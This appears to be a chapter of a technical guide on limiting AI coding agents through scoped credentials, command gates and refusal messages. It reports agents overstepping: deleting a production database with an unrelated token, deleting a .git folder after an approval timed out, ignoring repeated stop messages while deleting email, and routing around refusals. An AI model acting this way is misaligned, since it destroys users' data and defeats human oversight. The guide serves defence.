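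NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only what the current task needs. Sandboxed programs often inherit secrets that nobody meant to share, for instance through environment variables (named settings a program receives when it starts). Hermes's Docker setup has a list of variables to pass into the container, and Nous Research recommends leaving the list empty. Hermes also removes strings that look like keys from tool output before they enter the model's context. This prevents some accidental leaks, but it wouldn't stop a program in the sandbox from reading a secret and sending it out directly.

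Injecting credentials through a proxy prevents the agent from copying a token, but the agent can still misuse it. If the proxy adds a GitHub token with all of the developer's permissions to any request, a compromised agent can delete repositories without seeing the token. So the developer also has to limit what the token can do.

### Short-lived tokens with narrow scope

A token's scope is the set of resources it covers and the actions it permits on them. For the laptop agent, the developer can create a GitHub token that covers one repository and can't change its settings. For the cloud account, the developer can create a role that can only read the logs.

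A stolen token works only until it expires, so a thief who finds a one-hour token in the previous day's log cannot use it. NVIDIA suggests a credential broker, a service that issues short-lived tokens on demand. The agent must not have access to the broker's own long-lived credential, or it could issue itself new tokens.

Short token lifetimes are much less useful against immediate damage. An agent can destroy a company's data in seconds, well before a one-hour token expires.

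### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database in this way on 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database. No attacker was involved. According to founder Jer Crane's account in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, but that volume held production data.

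The agent used a token from a file unrelated to the task. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, Crane had created the token to manage the company's web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds. At first, the latest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. Three days later, according to Tom's Hardware, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full.

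Railway gives its account in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway and its customer agree on the main facts, although they had different reputations to protect. The token was valid, and the API, which programs use to send Railway instructions, deleted the volume immediately. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

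Most of the limits described so far would not have prevented this. The agent was working on systems hosted at Railway, so a list of allowed domains would probably have included Railway's. A gate for dangerous shell commands probably would not have flagged an ordinary web request. PocketOS had also written safety rules for the agent, but these were instructions, and the agent broke them. A 35-second halt would also have come too late.

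A narrower token probably would have prevented it, because one limited to the staging environment should not have worked on production. Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace, a project, or a single environment within a project, and this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

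### Limits at the resource

The service that holds the data can enforce its own limits, which apply however a request arrives and whichever valid token it uses. These limits are the last defence when someone has left a powerful token in a forgotten file.

**Read-only roles.** An administrator can give the agent a database account that can read data but not change it. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access far more widely than one that can write to production. A read-only agent can still leak whatever it reads, so it needs egress control too.

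Many cloud services offer **deletion protection**, a setting that blocks deletion of a resource until someone turns it off. It prevents accidental deletions even if the agent has permission to turn it off, though an overeager agent might do so to finish its task. It stops a hostile agent only if turning it off requires a credential the agent doesn't have.

**Delayed deletion.** Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out any deletion, including those requested through the API. This delay would have saved PocketOS's data, because Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. But it is too short if an agent deletes something on a Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday. Operators whose agents work at weekends should look for a longer delay or set up an alert for every scheduled deletion.

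The delay protects deleted volumes, but it doesn't cover an agent with write access overwriting every record in a database without deleting the volume. Abdelwahab's claim that the change means this problem can't happen again is fair only for deleted volumes.

**Separate backups.** Railway kept a volume's backups with the volume, so deleting the volume made both unavailable to the customer. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not the customer has set up backups. An operator should keep at least one copy in a different account, under a credential the agent never has. If backups run nightly and someone has tested restoring them, a deletion loses at most about a day's data. The operator should also keep older copies, because an error that goes unnoticed for a week will be in every backup from that week.

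**Approval enforced by the service.** An approval is a barrier to an agent only if it requires a credential the agent doesn't have. Crane complained that Railway's API hadn't even asked for someone to type "DELETE". That would have given the agent a chance to reconsider, but the agent could have typed the word itself. Railway's staged changes feature holds changes to a project for review until someone deploys them, but it restrains an agent only if the agent's token can't deploy. GitHub can similarly refuse changes to a project's main branch until another person has approved them.

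Railway's website already had safeguards that its API lacked, and agents mostly use APIs. An auditor should therefore test each protection with the agent's own token, on a resource that nobody needs.

### What local checkpoints can undo

If the agent misunderstands the clean-up and deletes source files, Hermes's optional checkpoints can restore them. But Hermes takes a snapshot only when it edits files itself or recognises a destructive command such as `rm` or `git reset`, so there may be no snapshot from just before a script does damage.

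Checkpoints cover project files on the developer's machine. They can't restore a remote database, recall an email or withdraw a package that other people have installed. They also can't reverse a leak, so if a secret may have left the machine, the developer has to revoke it and issue a new one.

Restoring a checkpoint also removes the last turn of the conversation. If the agent changed a remote system during that turn, the change is still there, but the model may have no record of it. The developer should check remote systems before letting the agent continue.

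### The laptop's credentials before and after

The developer can now go through every credential on the laptop. Besides the cloud credentials and the GitHub token, it holds login keys for servers, the secrets in the project's `.env` file, and the agent's key for the model provider. The last column assumes that the container and the proxy work as intended.

| Credential | What it can reach | Worst loss before | Limits | Worst loss after |
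|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credentials | The whole cloud account, including the production database | Customer data stolen, then deleted along with its backups | Held by a separate service that can only read a log, list the servers and restart the test server; backups in another account | Private details from a log reach the model's context; the test server restarts at a bad time |
| GitHub token | Every repository the developer can write to | Private code stolen, repositories deleted, malicious code sent to users | Replaced by a one-day token for one repository, which the proxy adds to requests; protected main branch | Damaged side branches in one repository; bad code that a reviewer fails to notice |
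| Server login keys | Every server the developer can log in to | An attacker controls those servers | Left out of the container | None through the agent |
| Secrets in `.env` | Outside services the project uses, such as payments and email | Real payments, or messages to real customers | Replaced by keys for test accounts | Spoiled test data |
| Model provider key | The developer's account with the provider | A large bill, or access to files stored there | Held by the proxy, with a spending limit | A bill up to the limit |

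The agent can still find out why the tests fail and delete old files, because neither task needs the access the developer has removed.

Finally, the developer should revoke the old cloud keys and GitHub token at the services that issued them. Deleting the files from the laptop isn't enough, because a copy left in a backup or a forgotten script would still work, as the token at PocketOS did.

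## Writing the gate's rules

The container, the proxy and the narrower credentials limit what the laptop agent can damage. But it can still write to the project folder, which may hold days of uncommitted work, and it can still use its GitHub token to damage side branches. The gate now has to catch accidents in both places without interrupting so often that the developer switches it off.

### Which rule wins

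Several rules can match the same command, so a gate needs a fixed order. Refusals should come first, so that no approval can undo them. According to Nous Research, Hermes handles a shell command in this order:

1. It refuses anything on a fixed blocklist, which is part of the program and has no override.
2. It refuses anything that matches the operator's own deny rules. This list is empty until the operator writes some.
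3. It compares the command with its patterns for dangerous commands. A match leads to a prompt, or under the default setting to a second model's assessment.
4. It runs everything else.

The refusals in steps 1 and 2 still apply when a saved approval cancels the prompt in step 3 or when prompts are turned off altogether, which Hermes allows.

Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. A more specific rule gets no priority. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for `aws *` blocks `aws s3 ls` even if an allow rule names that exact command. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex applies the strictest decision among all matching rules. With either scheme, a developer can add a deny rule without checking whether an older allow rule overrides it.

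The products differ more in how they handle commands that no rule mentions. Hermes runs them. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before running them, unless they are on its built-in list of read-only commands or the sandbox covers them. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, but it produces more prompts.

### Refusals without an override

Hermes's fixed blocklist includes commands that wipe the root of the filesystem, format a disk or start a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until the machine stalls. A July 2026 version of the source code from Nous Research also lists commands that shut down the machine or delete the home folder. The home-folder rule is meant to prevent accidents like the one in which an agent tried to delete a file named `~`.

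According to comments in that code, the list is deliberately tiny and contains only irreversible actions. Damaging but recoverable commands get a prompt instead, and the comments give `git reset --hard` as an example. However, that command discards uncommitted changes, which can't be recovered unless something else kept a copy. Keeping the list short is still right, because if a rule without an override matches a harmless command by mistake, the agent can't run that command at all and the user has to run it in a separate terminal.

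The same caution applies to deny rules. In Hermes these are patterns in which `*` stands for any text. Nous Research suggests three for a work machine, and two of them match more than they appear to:

- `git push --force*` blocks force pushes, which overwrite the history of a shared branch. It also blocks `--force-with-lease`, a safer form that stops if the branch has changed since the developer last fetched it.
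- `*curl*|*sh*` is meant to stop the agent from downloading a script and feeding it straight into a shell. It matches any command that contains "curl", then a pipe, then the letters "sh", so it would refuse `curl https://example.com/log | grep pushed`.

A developer who wants to use these rules should try them on a week of ordinary commands first.

### Reading the command before matching it

Even when it isn't trying to evade the gate, a model may write the same command with an extra space, with the program's full path, or after another command on the same line. Hermes therefore converts each command into several standard forms before matching. It recognises commands despite simple quoting, identifies a program by name even when the command gives its path, and looks for commands inside chains and behind launchers such as `sudo` and `timeout`.

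It also tries to distinguish commands from mentions of them. `echo 'sudo -n id'` only prints text, so a deny rule for `sudo *` doesn't apply, though a looser rule for `*sudo*` would still match. Normalisation makes rules more reliable against accidents, but it can't make them complete because it doesn't work out what a script will do.

The parser can't handle some commands. Hermes refuses a command if its quotation marks don't pair up. This does little harm, because the shell would probably have rejected the command too, and the model can correct it. Claude Code asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command, and always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. Codex splits a chain into separate commands only if the chain consists of plain words joined by simple operators. Otherwise it treats the whole script as one command, so permission for `git add` doesn't cover a complicated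 script that includes it.

Asking is the better response to a command that is valid but complicated, because the agent may have a good reason for it.

### How broad to make a pattern

How broad a rule should be depends on what it does. If a rule that triggers a prompt is too broad, the developer answers a few extra questions. If a deny rule is too broad, it blocks useful work, but someone notices. If an allow rule is too broad, it lets harmful commands run without a prompt, so allow rules should be the narrowest.

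In practice, people write very broad rules. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had allowed every command beginning with the word `python`. One configuration file permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with approvals switched off.

A Python program can delete files, start other programs and contact servers, so a rule that allows every command beginning with `python` lets the agent do all of these without approval. In Codex, the rule also lets those commands run outside the sandbox. If 30% of an agent's accidents would come through such commands, the rule limits the gate's coverage to about 70%, however good the other patterns are. The users probably added it because they were tired of approving small scripts.

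Claude Code removes such rules when a session enters auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions. Anthropic lists what it drops:

- permission for all shell commands
- wildcard permission for interpreters such as Python
- package managers' commands for running scripts
- permission to start other agents
- permission for the tool that monitors background commands.

Auto mode suspends broad rules until the user leaves it, but keeps narrow ones such as `npm test` in force. Anthropic explains that if the broad rules stayed active, the commands most capable of causing damage would never reach the reviewing model. It also admits that any list of rules to drop will be incomplete.

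For allow rules, Anthropic recommends putting the wildcard after the subcommand, the word that specifies the action. The rule `git log *` lets the agent read the project's history, while `git *` allows every Git command, including destructive ones. OpenAI's *Auto-review* prefers precise permissions such as `cargo test` to broad ones such as `python` or `curl`. Even when a precise rule allows the agent to run tests, those tests still belong in a sandbox.

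If harmless commands keep causing prompts, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox before adding permissions, for example by making one scratch folder writable. This could prevent many prompts. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside the sandbox, and only 720 needed approval.

### How long an approval lasts

In Hermes, approvals that last longer also cover more commands. "Once" allows a single execution, but "session" allows any command that matches the same pattern. A developer who chooses "session" when deleting one old folder may therefore have approved every recursive delete until the session ends.

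Claude Code saves most "don't ask again" answers for shell commands as rules for the current repository. If the developer approves `npm test` this way, Claude Code can run it with any arguments in all later sessions in that repository. Approval for file edits ends with the session. When the developer approves a chain of commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed permission, up to five. It offers the lasting options only if the prompt can show everything they would allow, which is a good principle for any gate.

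Codex has an even narrower form of approval for actions that its reviewing model has refused. The user can approve only one retry of the exact action that was refused, and the retry still goes through review.

For the laptop agent, "once" is the right answer to any command that deletes, overwrites or publishes something. "Session" suits a repetitive task that the developer is watching. "Always" should be for commands that are harmless in every variation. The developer should reread the saved list regularly, since an approval stays on it until someone removes it.

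Hermes can propose additions to the list. The command `hermes approvals suggest` searches the last 90 days for flagged commands that ran, and suggests permanent approval for patterns that appear at least twice. It never suggests some classes, including recursive deletes, `sudo` and edits to credentials, however often the user has approved them. Nothing changes until the user picks from the suggestions. This is a sensible way to reduce prompts, though a high count shows only that someone repeatedly approved the pattern.

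### When nobody answers

If an approval prompt times out, the gate should refuse the action. Hermes doesn't let the user reopen an expired prompt, and it tells the agent not to retry on its own in the same turn. A user who still wants the command can ask for it in a new message, which produces a new prompt. Hermes doesn't count a timeout as a denial, and Codex also reports the two separately, because an unanswered prompt is not evidence that the action was dangerous.

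The length of the wait matters mainly when the agent has other work to do. In auto mode, Claude Code's prompt to approve deleting a critical folder, such as the home folder or the project itself, expires after two minutes. No allow rule can approve a deletion that Claude Code recognises as one of these. After three such prompts expire unanswered, Claude Code denies further ones immediately until the user sends a new message. Pressing any key stops the countdown, so a developer has time to finish reading the command before answering.

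Waiting for approval is pointless when the operator knows nobody will be there to give it. Hermes has separate settings for scheduled jobs, single-question runs and sessions started by other programs. By default, all three refuse flagged commands immediately. An operator can change them to `approve`, but then every flagged command runs unless a blocklist or deny rule stops it.

Saved approvals still apply when the agent runs as a scheduled job. If the developer permanently allowed a whole pattern while working at the laptop, a job that runs at three in the morning can use that permission too. The developer should give scheduled jobs their own configuration, or at least check the saved approvals before scheduling a job.

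Hermes's unattended agent can still run any command that no pattern matches. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode is stricter because it refuses everything that would otherwise cause a prompt. The agent can run only read-only commands and whatever the operator or a hook has allowed in advance. For a nightly job that runs the tests and writes a report, three or four allow rules would be enough, and a missing rule would stop the job rather than let the agent try something else.

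### Keeping the gate inside a container

When Hermes sends commands to a container, it doesn't check them against the dangerous-command patterns or, according to the July source code, the fixed blocklist. Nous Research writes that a container backend "eliminates the need for dangerous command approval entirely".

The container protects the laptop's operating system but not the developer's work. The mounted project is the real folder, so a recursive delete inside the container removes the real files. A force push damages the branch on GitHub wherever the command runs. The gate is still useful for accidents the container doesn't prevent.

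Operator deny rules still apply inside containers, so the developer can forbid force pushes there. Deleting a project folder is harder to handle, because the developer sometimes wants it and this setup can only forbid it or allow it without asking for approval.

Nous Research's suggested configuration for a cautious user has this problem. It sets approvals to manual, with a comment that the user will see every flagged command. But it also runs commands in Docker, where Hermes doesn't flag them. A developer who copied it would see hardly any prompts to approve commands and might conclude that the agent was behaving well.

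Putting the whole agent in a container, which the laptop agent needs anyway, solves this. Hermes then runs commands locally inside that container, so the full gate stays on. In its security policy, Nous Research describes the gate in this arrangement as accident prevention on top of a real boundary.

Some patterns are hardly worth a prompt in a disposable container. If the agent stops a system service or loosens file permissions there, the developer can rebuild the container. The developer could permanently allow those patterns, as long as the saved list is never used when the agent runs on the host. The gate should still prompt for deletions in the project and changes to remote systems.

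Claude Code comes close to this division by default, because a specific ask rule, such as `git push *`, still triggers a prompt when the command is sandboxed.

### Ten commands from the laptop agent

Suppose the laptop agent runs Hermes inside a container with the full gate on. The developer has set approvals to manual, written one deny rule, `git push --force*`, and saved no approvals. The table shows ten commands from the agent's work on the failing tests and the clean-up.

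| Command | Effect | Rule it meets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | Lists files | None | Runs |
| `pytest -x` | Runs the tests until one fails | None | Runs |
| `pip install -r requirements.txt` | Installs the project's dependencies | None | Runs |
| `cp tests/test_login.py /tmp/` | Copies a test to experiment on | None | Runs |
| `python -c "import app; print(app.VERSION)"` | Prints a version number | Prompt pattern for inline scripts | Needless prompt |
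| `git reset --hard` | Discards the developer's uncommitted work | Prompt pattern for Git resets | Developer denies it |
| `rm -rf src/legacy` | Deletes code that the project still uses | Prompt pattern for recursive deletes | Developer denies it |
| `git push --force origin fix-tests` | Overwrites a colleague's commits | Deny rule | Refused |
| `rm -rf ~` | Deletes the home folder instead of a stray folder named `~` | Fixed blocklist | Refused |
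| `cp tests/seed.db data/dev.db` | Replaces the developer's local database with test data | None | Missed accident |

The rules catch four of the five harmful commands in this table, so the catch rate is 80%. The false-negative rate, the share of harmful commands that the rules let through, is 20%. The rules also cause a prompt for one of the five harmless commands, so the false-positive rate, or needless-prompt rate, is also 20%. Harmful commands are much rarer in real work than in this table, but that doesn't affect either rate, because one is calculated only from harmful commands and the other only from harmless ones.

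If the developer wrongly approved a quarter of the harmful commands that caused prompts, the gate would stop an average of 3.5 of the 5, or 3 if all four catches had depended on prompts. The gate refuses two of the commands outright, even if the developer isn't paying attention, so deny rules are a good choice for commands that are never acceptable.

The missed accident is an overwrite, the most common kind of damage in the incident reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered. A new pattern could catch it:

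| Added pattern | Harmful commands caught | Needless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| `cp *` | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| `cp * data/*` | 5 of 5 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

In Claude Code, the new pattern would be an ask rule. Hermes's documented settings let the operator add deny rules but not prompt patterns, so there the pattern would have to be a deny rule, which would block the copies outright.

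The narrow pattern looks ideal only because the developer wrote it after seeing the accident. It would miss a later overwrite in another folder. The broad pattern would catch more of those, but it would also trigger a prompt for every copy.

Whether that trade-off is reasonable depends on how many commands the agent runs. Suppose it runs 10,000, of which 5 are harmful, and the rules catch 4 of those while stopping 1% of the harmless ones. The developer sees about 100 needless prompts. If a new pattern catches the fifth harmful command but stops 2% of the harmless ones, the developer answers about 100 more prompts to prevent one more accident. That is worthwhile if the accident would destroy a database, but not if it would delete a file that Git can restore. The extra prompts also make people read each one less carefully.

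### Building the test set

Ten invented commands can show how the rates work, but the developer needs two collections of real commands, one harmful and one harmless, to measure how good a rule set is.

Real examples of harmful actions are scarce. For its tests of auto mode, Anthropic assembled only 52 real overeager actions, from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. OpenAI found too few dangerous cases in its internal traffic, so it added synthetic ones. A small team can start with its own mishaps and add cases from public incident reports, rewritten to fit its own folders and branches.

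Commands that users denied are easy to collect because the gate has already recorded them, but a test set built only from these would give the current rules a perfect score, since the gate flagged every one. Evidence of the accidents it missed is in other places, such as restored checkpoints, recovered backups and messages in which someone asks who deleted a branch.

The harmless collection should be a random sample of everything the agent ran. Anthropic used 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. Past approvals are useful too, but by themselves they have the opposite bias, because each of those commands triggered a prompt. They also aren't all harmless, since someone may have approved a bad command without reading it. The developer should therefore label each command by asking whether the user would have wanted its actual effect at the time.

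Hermes keeps past commands in its session database, and Codex stores transcripts of its automatic reviews. Hermes's database holds each command as it ran, including any password or token, so the developer should remove secrets before sharing the collection.

The developer can then run the rules over both collections without executing anything. Codex has a command for this, `codex execpolicy check`, which reports the decision for a given command and the rules that matched. A Codex rule can also carry its own test cases:

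```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "prompt",
    match = ["git push origin fix-tests"],
    not_match = ["git status"],
)
```

Codex checks these examples whenever it loads the rules, so a mistake shows up before the rule takes effect.

A small collection gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If a rule set catches 24 of 30 harmful commands, the true rate could be from about 63% to 90%, at 95% confidence, even if the 30 are a random sample of accidents. The developer should set aside some cases without looking at them until the patterns are written, since rules do well on the accidents that inspired them. Before adding a pattern for a new accident, the developer should run the existing rules on it and record whether they would have caught it. Over a year, that record will give a better estimate of the catch rate than the original test.

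## What the agent is told when the gate refuses

A rule that catches a harmful command stops only that command. Its benefit depends partly on *r*, the share of stopped actions that the agent then completes by another route. The wording of the refusal can lower *r*, because the model reads it before choosing what to do next.

### A refusal that backfired

On 13 May 2026, a Hermes user walked away in the middle of a Slack conversation. The agent asked for approval to run `rm -rf .git`, which deletes the folder where Git keeps a project's history. The prompt timed out without an answer, and the agent removed the folder anyway. A user on Telegram independently reported similar behaviour.

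This account comes from a developer's note on a code change, in GitCode's mirror of the Hermes repository. The developers concluded that the gate had worked, since it had blocked the command and returned a refusal. They blamed the refusal's wording, "BLOCKED: Command timed out. Do NOT retry this command." They thought some models took this as a suggestion to get the same result with a different command.

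The new message forbids the agent from retrying the command, rephrasing it, or achieving the same outcome with another command. It ends with "Silence is not consent." The developers also added a test that fails if anyone removes the key phrases.

This is fairly direct but limited evidence that wording matters. The note includes no figures for how often agents worked around the old message or the new one. The diagnosis also slightly understates the gate's failure. If the agent deleted the folder after the refusal, its second attempt must have got past the gate, so the gate's coverage failed as well as its wording.

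### Bare errors and fuller refusals

Coding agents often hit errors, such as a missing package or a mistyped path, and usually the right response is to try something else. Trębacz and colleagues point out that Codex's main agent is optimised to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. If a refusal looks like an ordinary error, the model is likely to try something else then too.

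Some sample code encourages this. The examples in *Human in the Loop*, a guide for developers who use the Symfony web framework, return only "Tool blocked by policy." or "User denied tool execution." If the laptop agent got the second message after trying to delete `src/legacy`, it would have to guess whether the developer objected to deleting that folder, to deleting it now, or to the whole clean-up.

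The errors from Hermes's file tools are more specific. They show the path and whether it is a protected credential file or lies outside the permitted folders. Nous Research warns that even after such an error, the model may claim the edit succeeded, and advises users to trust the footer in which Hermes reports its own check of file changes.

Codex deliberately distinguishes a reviewing model's refusal from an ordinary sandbox error. According to OpenAI, it returns the reviewer's reasons with three instructions:

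- Don't pursue the same outcome through a workaround, indirect execution or by circumventing the policy.
- Continue only with a materially safer alternative.
- Otherwise, stop and ask the user.

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it returns a reason. According to Anthropic, it also instructs the model to treat the boundary in good faith, look for a safer path, and not try to bypass the block. In Hermes, when a command matches one of the operator's deny rules, the agent receives an error with an instruction not to retry or rephrase the command.

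Hermes has also used a looser instruction. In April 2026, a few weeks before the `.git` incident, its developers merged a change that set how scheduled jobs handle commands needing approval (GitHub, 2026). When a command is blocked, the agent gets a message to find an alternative, and the job keeps running. The current documentation still says that after an unattended refusal, the agent "must find another path".

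That phrase is ambiguous, because the path could lead to the user's goal or to the outcome that the gate blocked. The developer wants a tidy project, and deleting `src/legacy` is one way to get it. The agent could still help by leaving the folder alone and listing the files it believes are obsolete, but if it removes the folder some other way, it produces the blocked outcome. A refusal should rule out that outcome and let the agent keep working toward the goal, which Codex's three instructions do well. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of the refusals it received.

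Letting the agent continue also makes a gate's mistakes less disruptive. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in Anthropic's tests. If each wrong block had ended the session, long tasks would often have failed. Instead, Claude usually retries once and then finds another way.

### When nobody has decided

A timeout and a denial both stop the command, but the agent should draw different conclusions from them. A denial means the user rejected the command, while a prompt may time out because nobody saw it.

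Since the `.git` incident, Hermes has used the same three prohibitions for denials and timeouts, adding the sentence about silence only for timeouts. It also records the outcome as "timeout" or "denied" in a separate field, so other programs can tell them apart without interpreting the message.

A good timeout message should include both the sentence about silence and Codex's reminder that the action may still be safe. An agent that is told only that silence isn't consent may abandon a step the user wanted, but the reminder alone gives it a reason to go ahead.

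| What happened | What the agent should conclude | What it may do next |
|---|---|---|
| A rule refused the command | The operator has ruled this out in advance | Pursue the goal another way, or ask the user |
| The user denied it | The user doesn't want this done | Ask what the user wants instead |
| Nobody answered | Nobody has judged the action | Do other work, and ask again when the user returns |
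| The gate couldn't parse it | The command contains a mistake | Correct the command and resubmit it |

A well-worded message doesn't help if the program approves a request when nobody responds. A design document lists this as a gap in OpenClaw's existing system, where one setting can still turn a timeout into an approval.

The sample code in *What happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026), written for Microsoft's Agent Framework, handles silence more strictly. The user has five seconds to answer each request. If the answer is missing or invalid, the program asks again, up to five times in all, and then denies the action. Five seconds is too short to read a complicated command. Once the user has denied something, the denial holds for the rest of that prompt, a rule worth copying because it stops the agent from asking repeatedly until the user gives in.

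### Three agents at an enforced gate

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested whether a file of written rules controls coding agents, with an enforced gate as the comparison. Dhuri fixed the hypotheses and analysis code in advance and deposited them in an archive before the main run in October 2026. Four agents did ordinary programming tasks: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Gemini CLI's prepaid credit ran out, so only the other three also faced four boundaries that Dhuri had built:

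- **A refused request.** The permitted route to a service refuses the agent, but the documentation describes an older route, marked "do not use", that would complete the job.
- **A destructive shortcut.** The agent's own token doesn't work. A more powerful one is in a file that the task doesn't need, and the documentation describes an administrative route that destroys data.
- **A planted instruction.** Something the agent reads tells it to send its token to a particular address.
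- **A planted package.** A file recommends an invented software package that the task doesn't need.

Each agent worked on five small repositories per boundary, once with no rules file, once with the rules file and once with a neutral file of similar length. The agents' own permission prompts were turned off. At the first three boundaries, a gate could sit between the agent and a mock service. It compared each request with a fixed list of forbidden routes and returned the short error `blocked_by_gate` for any match.

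| Condition at the first three boundaries | Runs | Runs with a forbidden request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules file, gate on | 45 | 3 | The gate blocked every request |
| Rules file, gate on | 45 | 2 | The gate blocked every request |
| Neutral file, gate off | 45 | 7 | The requests reached the service, which itself refused them in 3 runs |

Agents attempted a crossing in 5 of the 90 runs with the gate. OpenCode made all five of those attempts, and six of the seven attempts made without the gate.

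The experiment can't answer Dhuri's original question because of an error in the script. Dhuri had planned to run the first two conditions with and without the gate, but the script ran them only with it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rules file reduces crossings when no gate is present. The 5 in 90 and the 7 in 45 are also hard to compare, because the runs without the gate had a different file. In six of the gated runs, the gate had removed the planted instruction, so the agent had nothing to obey. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance. Each condition had only 15 runs per boundary, fewer than the 20 Dhuri had set in advance as the minimum for a verdict.

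The gate blocked everything, which is also unsurprising because it sat outside the agent and Dhuri wrote its list for exactly these routes. Gating arbitrary shell commands is much harder.

In four of the five gated runs where OpenCode attempted a forbidden request, it sent no more after the first error. In the fifth, it sent seven forbidden requests of varying types, two of which carried a credential. One of those credentials was an administrator's token from a backup file, although the rules file forbade using credentials the agent hadn't been given for the task. OpenCode's final report disclosed the blocks and the use of that token.

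At the first boundary, where the service itself refused the permitted request, the agents stopped and reported the refusal in 44 of 45 runs. A plain refusal was therefore usually enough, at least for these agents on short tasks. Better wording can help only in the remaining cases. Dhuri's gate always used the same message, so the experiment can't show how much a fuller one would have helped.

There is weak evidence that written rules affect an agent's behaviour. In all five runs of the destructive-shortcut test without a rules file, OpenCode used a powerful token it had found. In five runs with the file, no such token reached the service, though the gate blocked one attempt.

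### A refusal for the laptop agent

Suppose the laptop agent tries to force-push its work to `fix-tests`, which would overwrite a colleague's commits, and the developer's deny rule stops it. A good refusal would be:

> `git push --force origin fix-tests` did not run. The operator forbids overwriting commits on shared branches. Do not remove or replace commits on `fix-tests` by any other means. You may push your work to a new branch, or merge the existing commits into your work and push normally. If neither is enough, stop and ask the user. Mention this refusal in your final report.

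The first sentence makes clear that nothing happened, so the model has less reason to assume that the push partly worked.

The second gives the rule's purpose instead of its pattern, `git push --force*`, so the model learns which result to avoid rather than which text. An attacker also learns slightly less about the rule's gaps from its purpose than from its exact pattern.

The prohibition that follows covers the outcome by any route, but only on one branch. If it were broader, the agent might give up on harmless work. In Dhuri's experiment, one line in the rules file required a unique key for any request that a client might repeat. Codex applied this to parts of the programs where the task hadn't asked for it, and the share of hidden tests it passed fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents lost less than 2.5 percentage points. An agent could also apply an instruction in a refusal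 too broadly, so the instruction should name the branch or folder it protects.

The two alternatives give the agent something useful to do. Whoever writes the rule has to choose them in advance, because a pattern-matching gate has no information about what the agent is trying to achieve. The writer should also check that the gate permits them, or it will refuse the agent again when it follows the advice. Some rules have no safe alternative, and their refusal messages should just instruct the agent to ask the user.

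Asking the user matters here because only a person can find out whether the colleague still needs those commits. The last sentence is for the developer, who may not have been watching and would otherwise learn of the attempt only from the log.

### An instruction that disappeared

A refusal is text in the model's context, so the agent can lose it later in the session. In February 2026, an agent similarly lost an instruction from Summer Yue, whom PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* identifies as director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence.

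Yue, quoted in Willison (2026), says she asked her OpenClaw agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. The same workflow had gone well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens the earlier conversation to make room. During compaction, the agent lost her instruction to wait, and it started deleting her email.

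Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone. A screenshot shows her asking what it was doing, then telling it three times within the next three minutes to stop. The agent kept issuing commands to delete old messages, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

Yue's own explanation accounts for the lost instruction but not for the agent's failure to obey the later messages. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) treats the incident as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that a person may intervene too late.

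No gate refused anything in this case. If a gate had required approval for each deletion, compaction would not have affected it, because the program would have stored the rule outside the conversation. Compaction can also remove an earlier refusal from the context, so a gate should check every command afresh and return the full message each time it refuses. A request to stop should also go to the harness or the container, which can end the process whether or not the model complies.

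### Repeated refusals as an alarm

However good the wording, some agents will keep trying, so the harness needs a limit on refusals.

| Product | In a row | Overall | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3 | 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn | Codex shows a warning and interrupts the turn |
| Claude Code, auto mode | 3 | 20 in a session | Claude Code stops the model and asks the user, or ends the process if it is running without a user interface |

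Both limits apply to refusals by a reviewing model. They also reduce an attacker's chances of getting something past the reviewer, because those chances grow with every attempt.

The limit of three refusals in a row catches an agent that keeps pushing at the same obstacle. In Codex, any review that doesn't end in a denial resets this count, so an agent that mixes refused actions with acceptable ones may never reach three. The overall limits are meant to catch such agents. Codex counts only recent refusals, so it can miss an agent that tries something forbidden only occasionally. Claude Code counts all refusals, so long harmless sessions can eventually reach its limit too. At Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent doing nothing wrong would collect 20 refusals in about 5,000 actions on average. An operator who runs very long tasks could use both kinds of limit and raise the one on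 total refusals.

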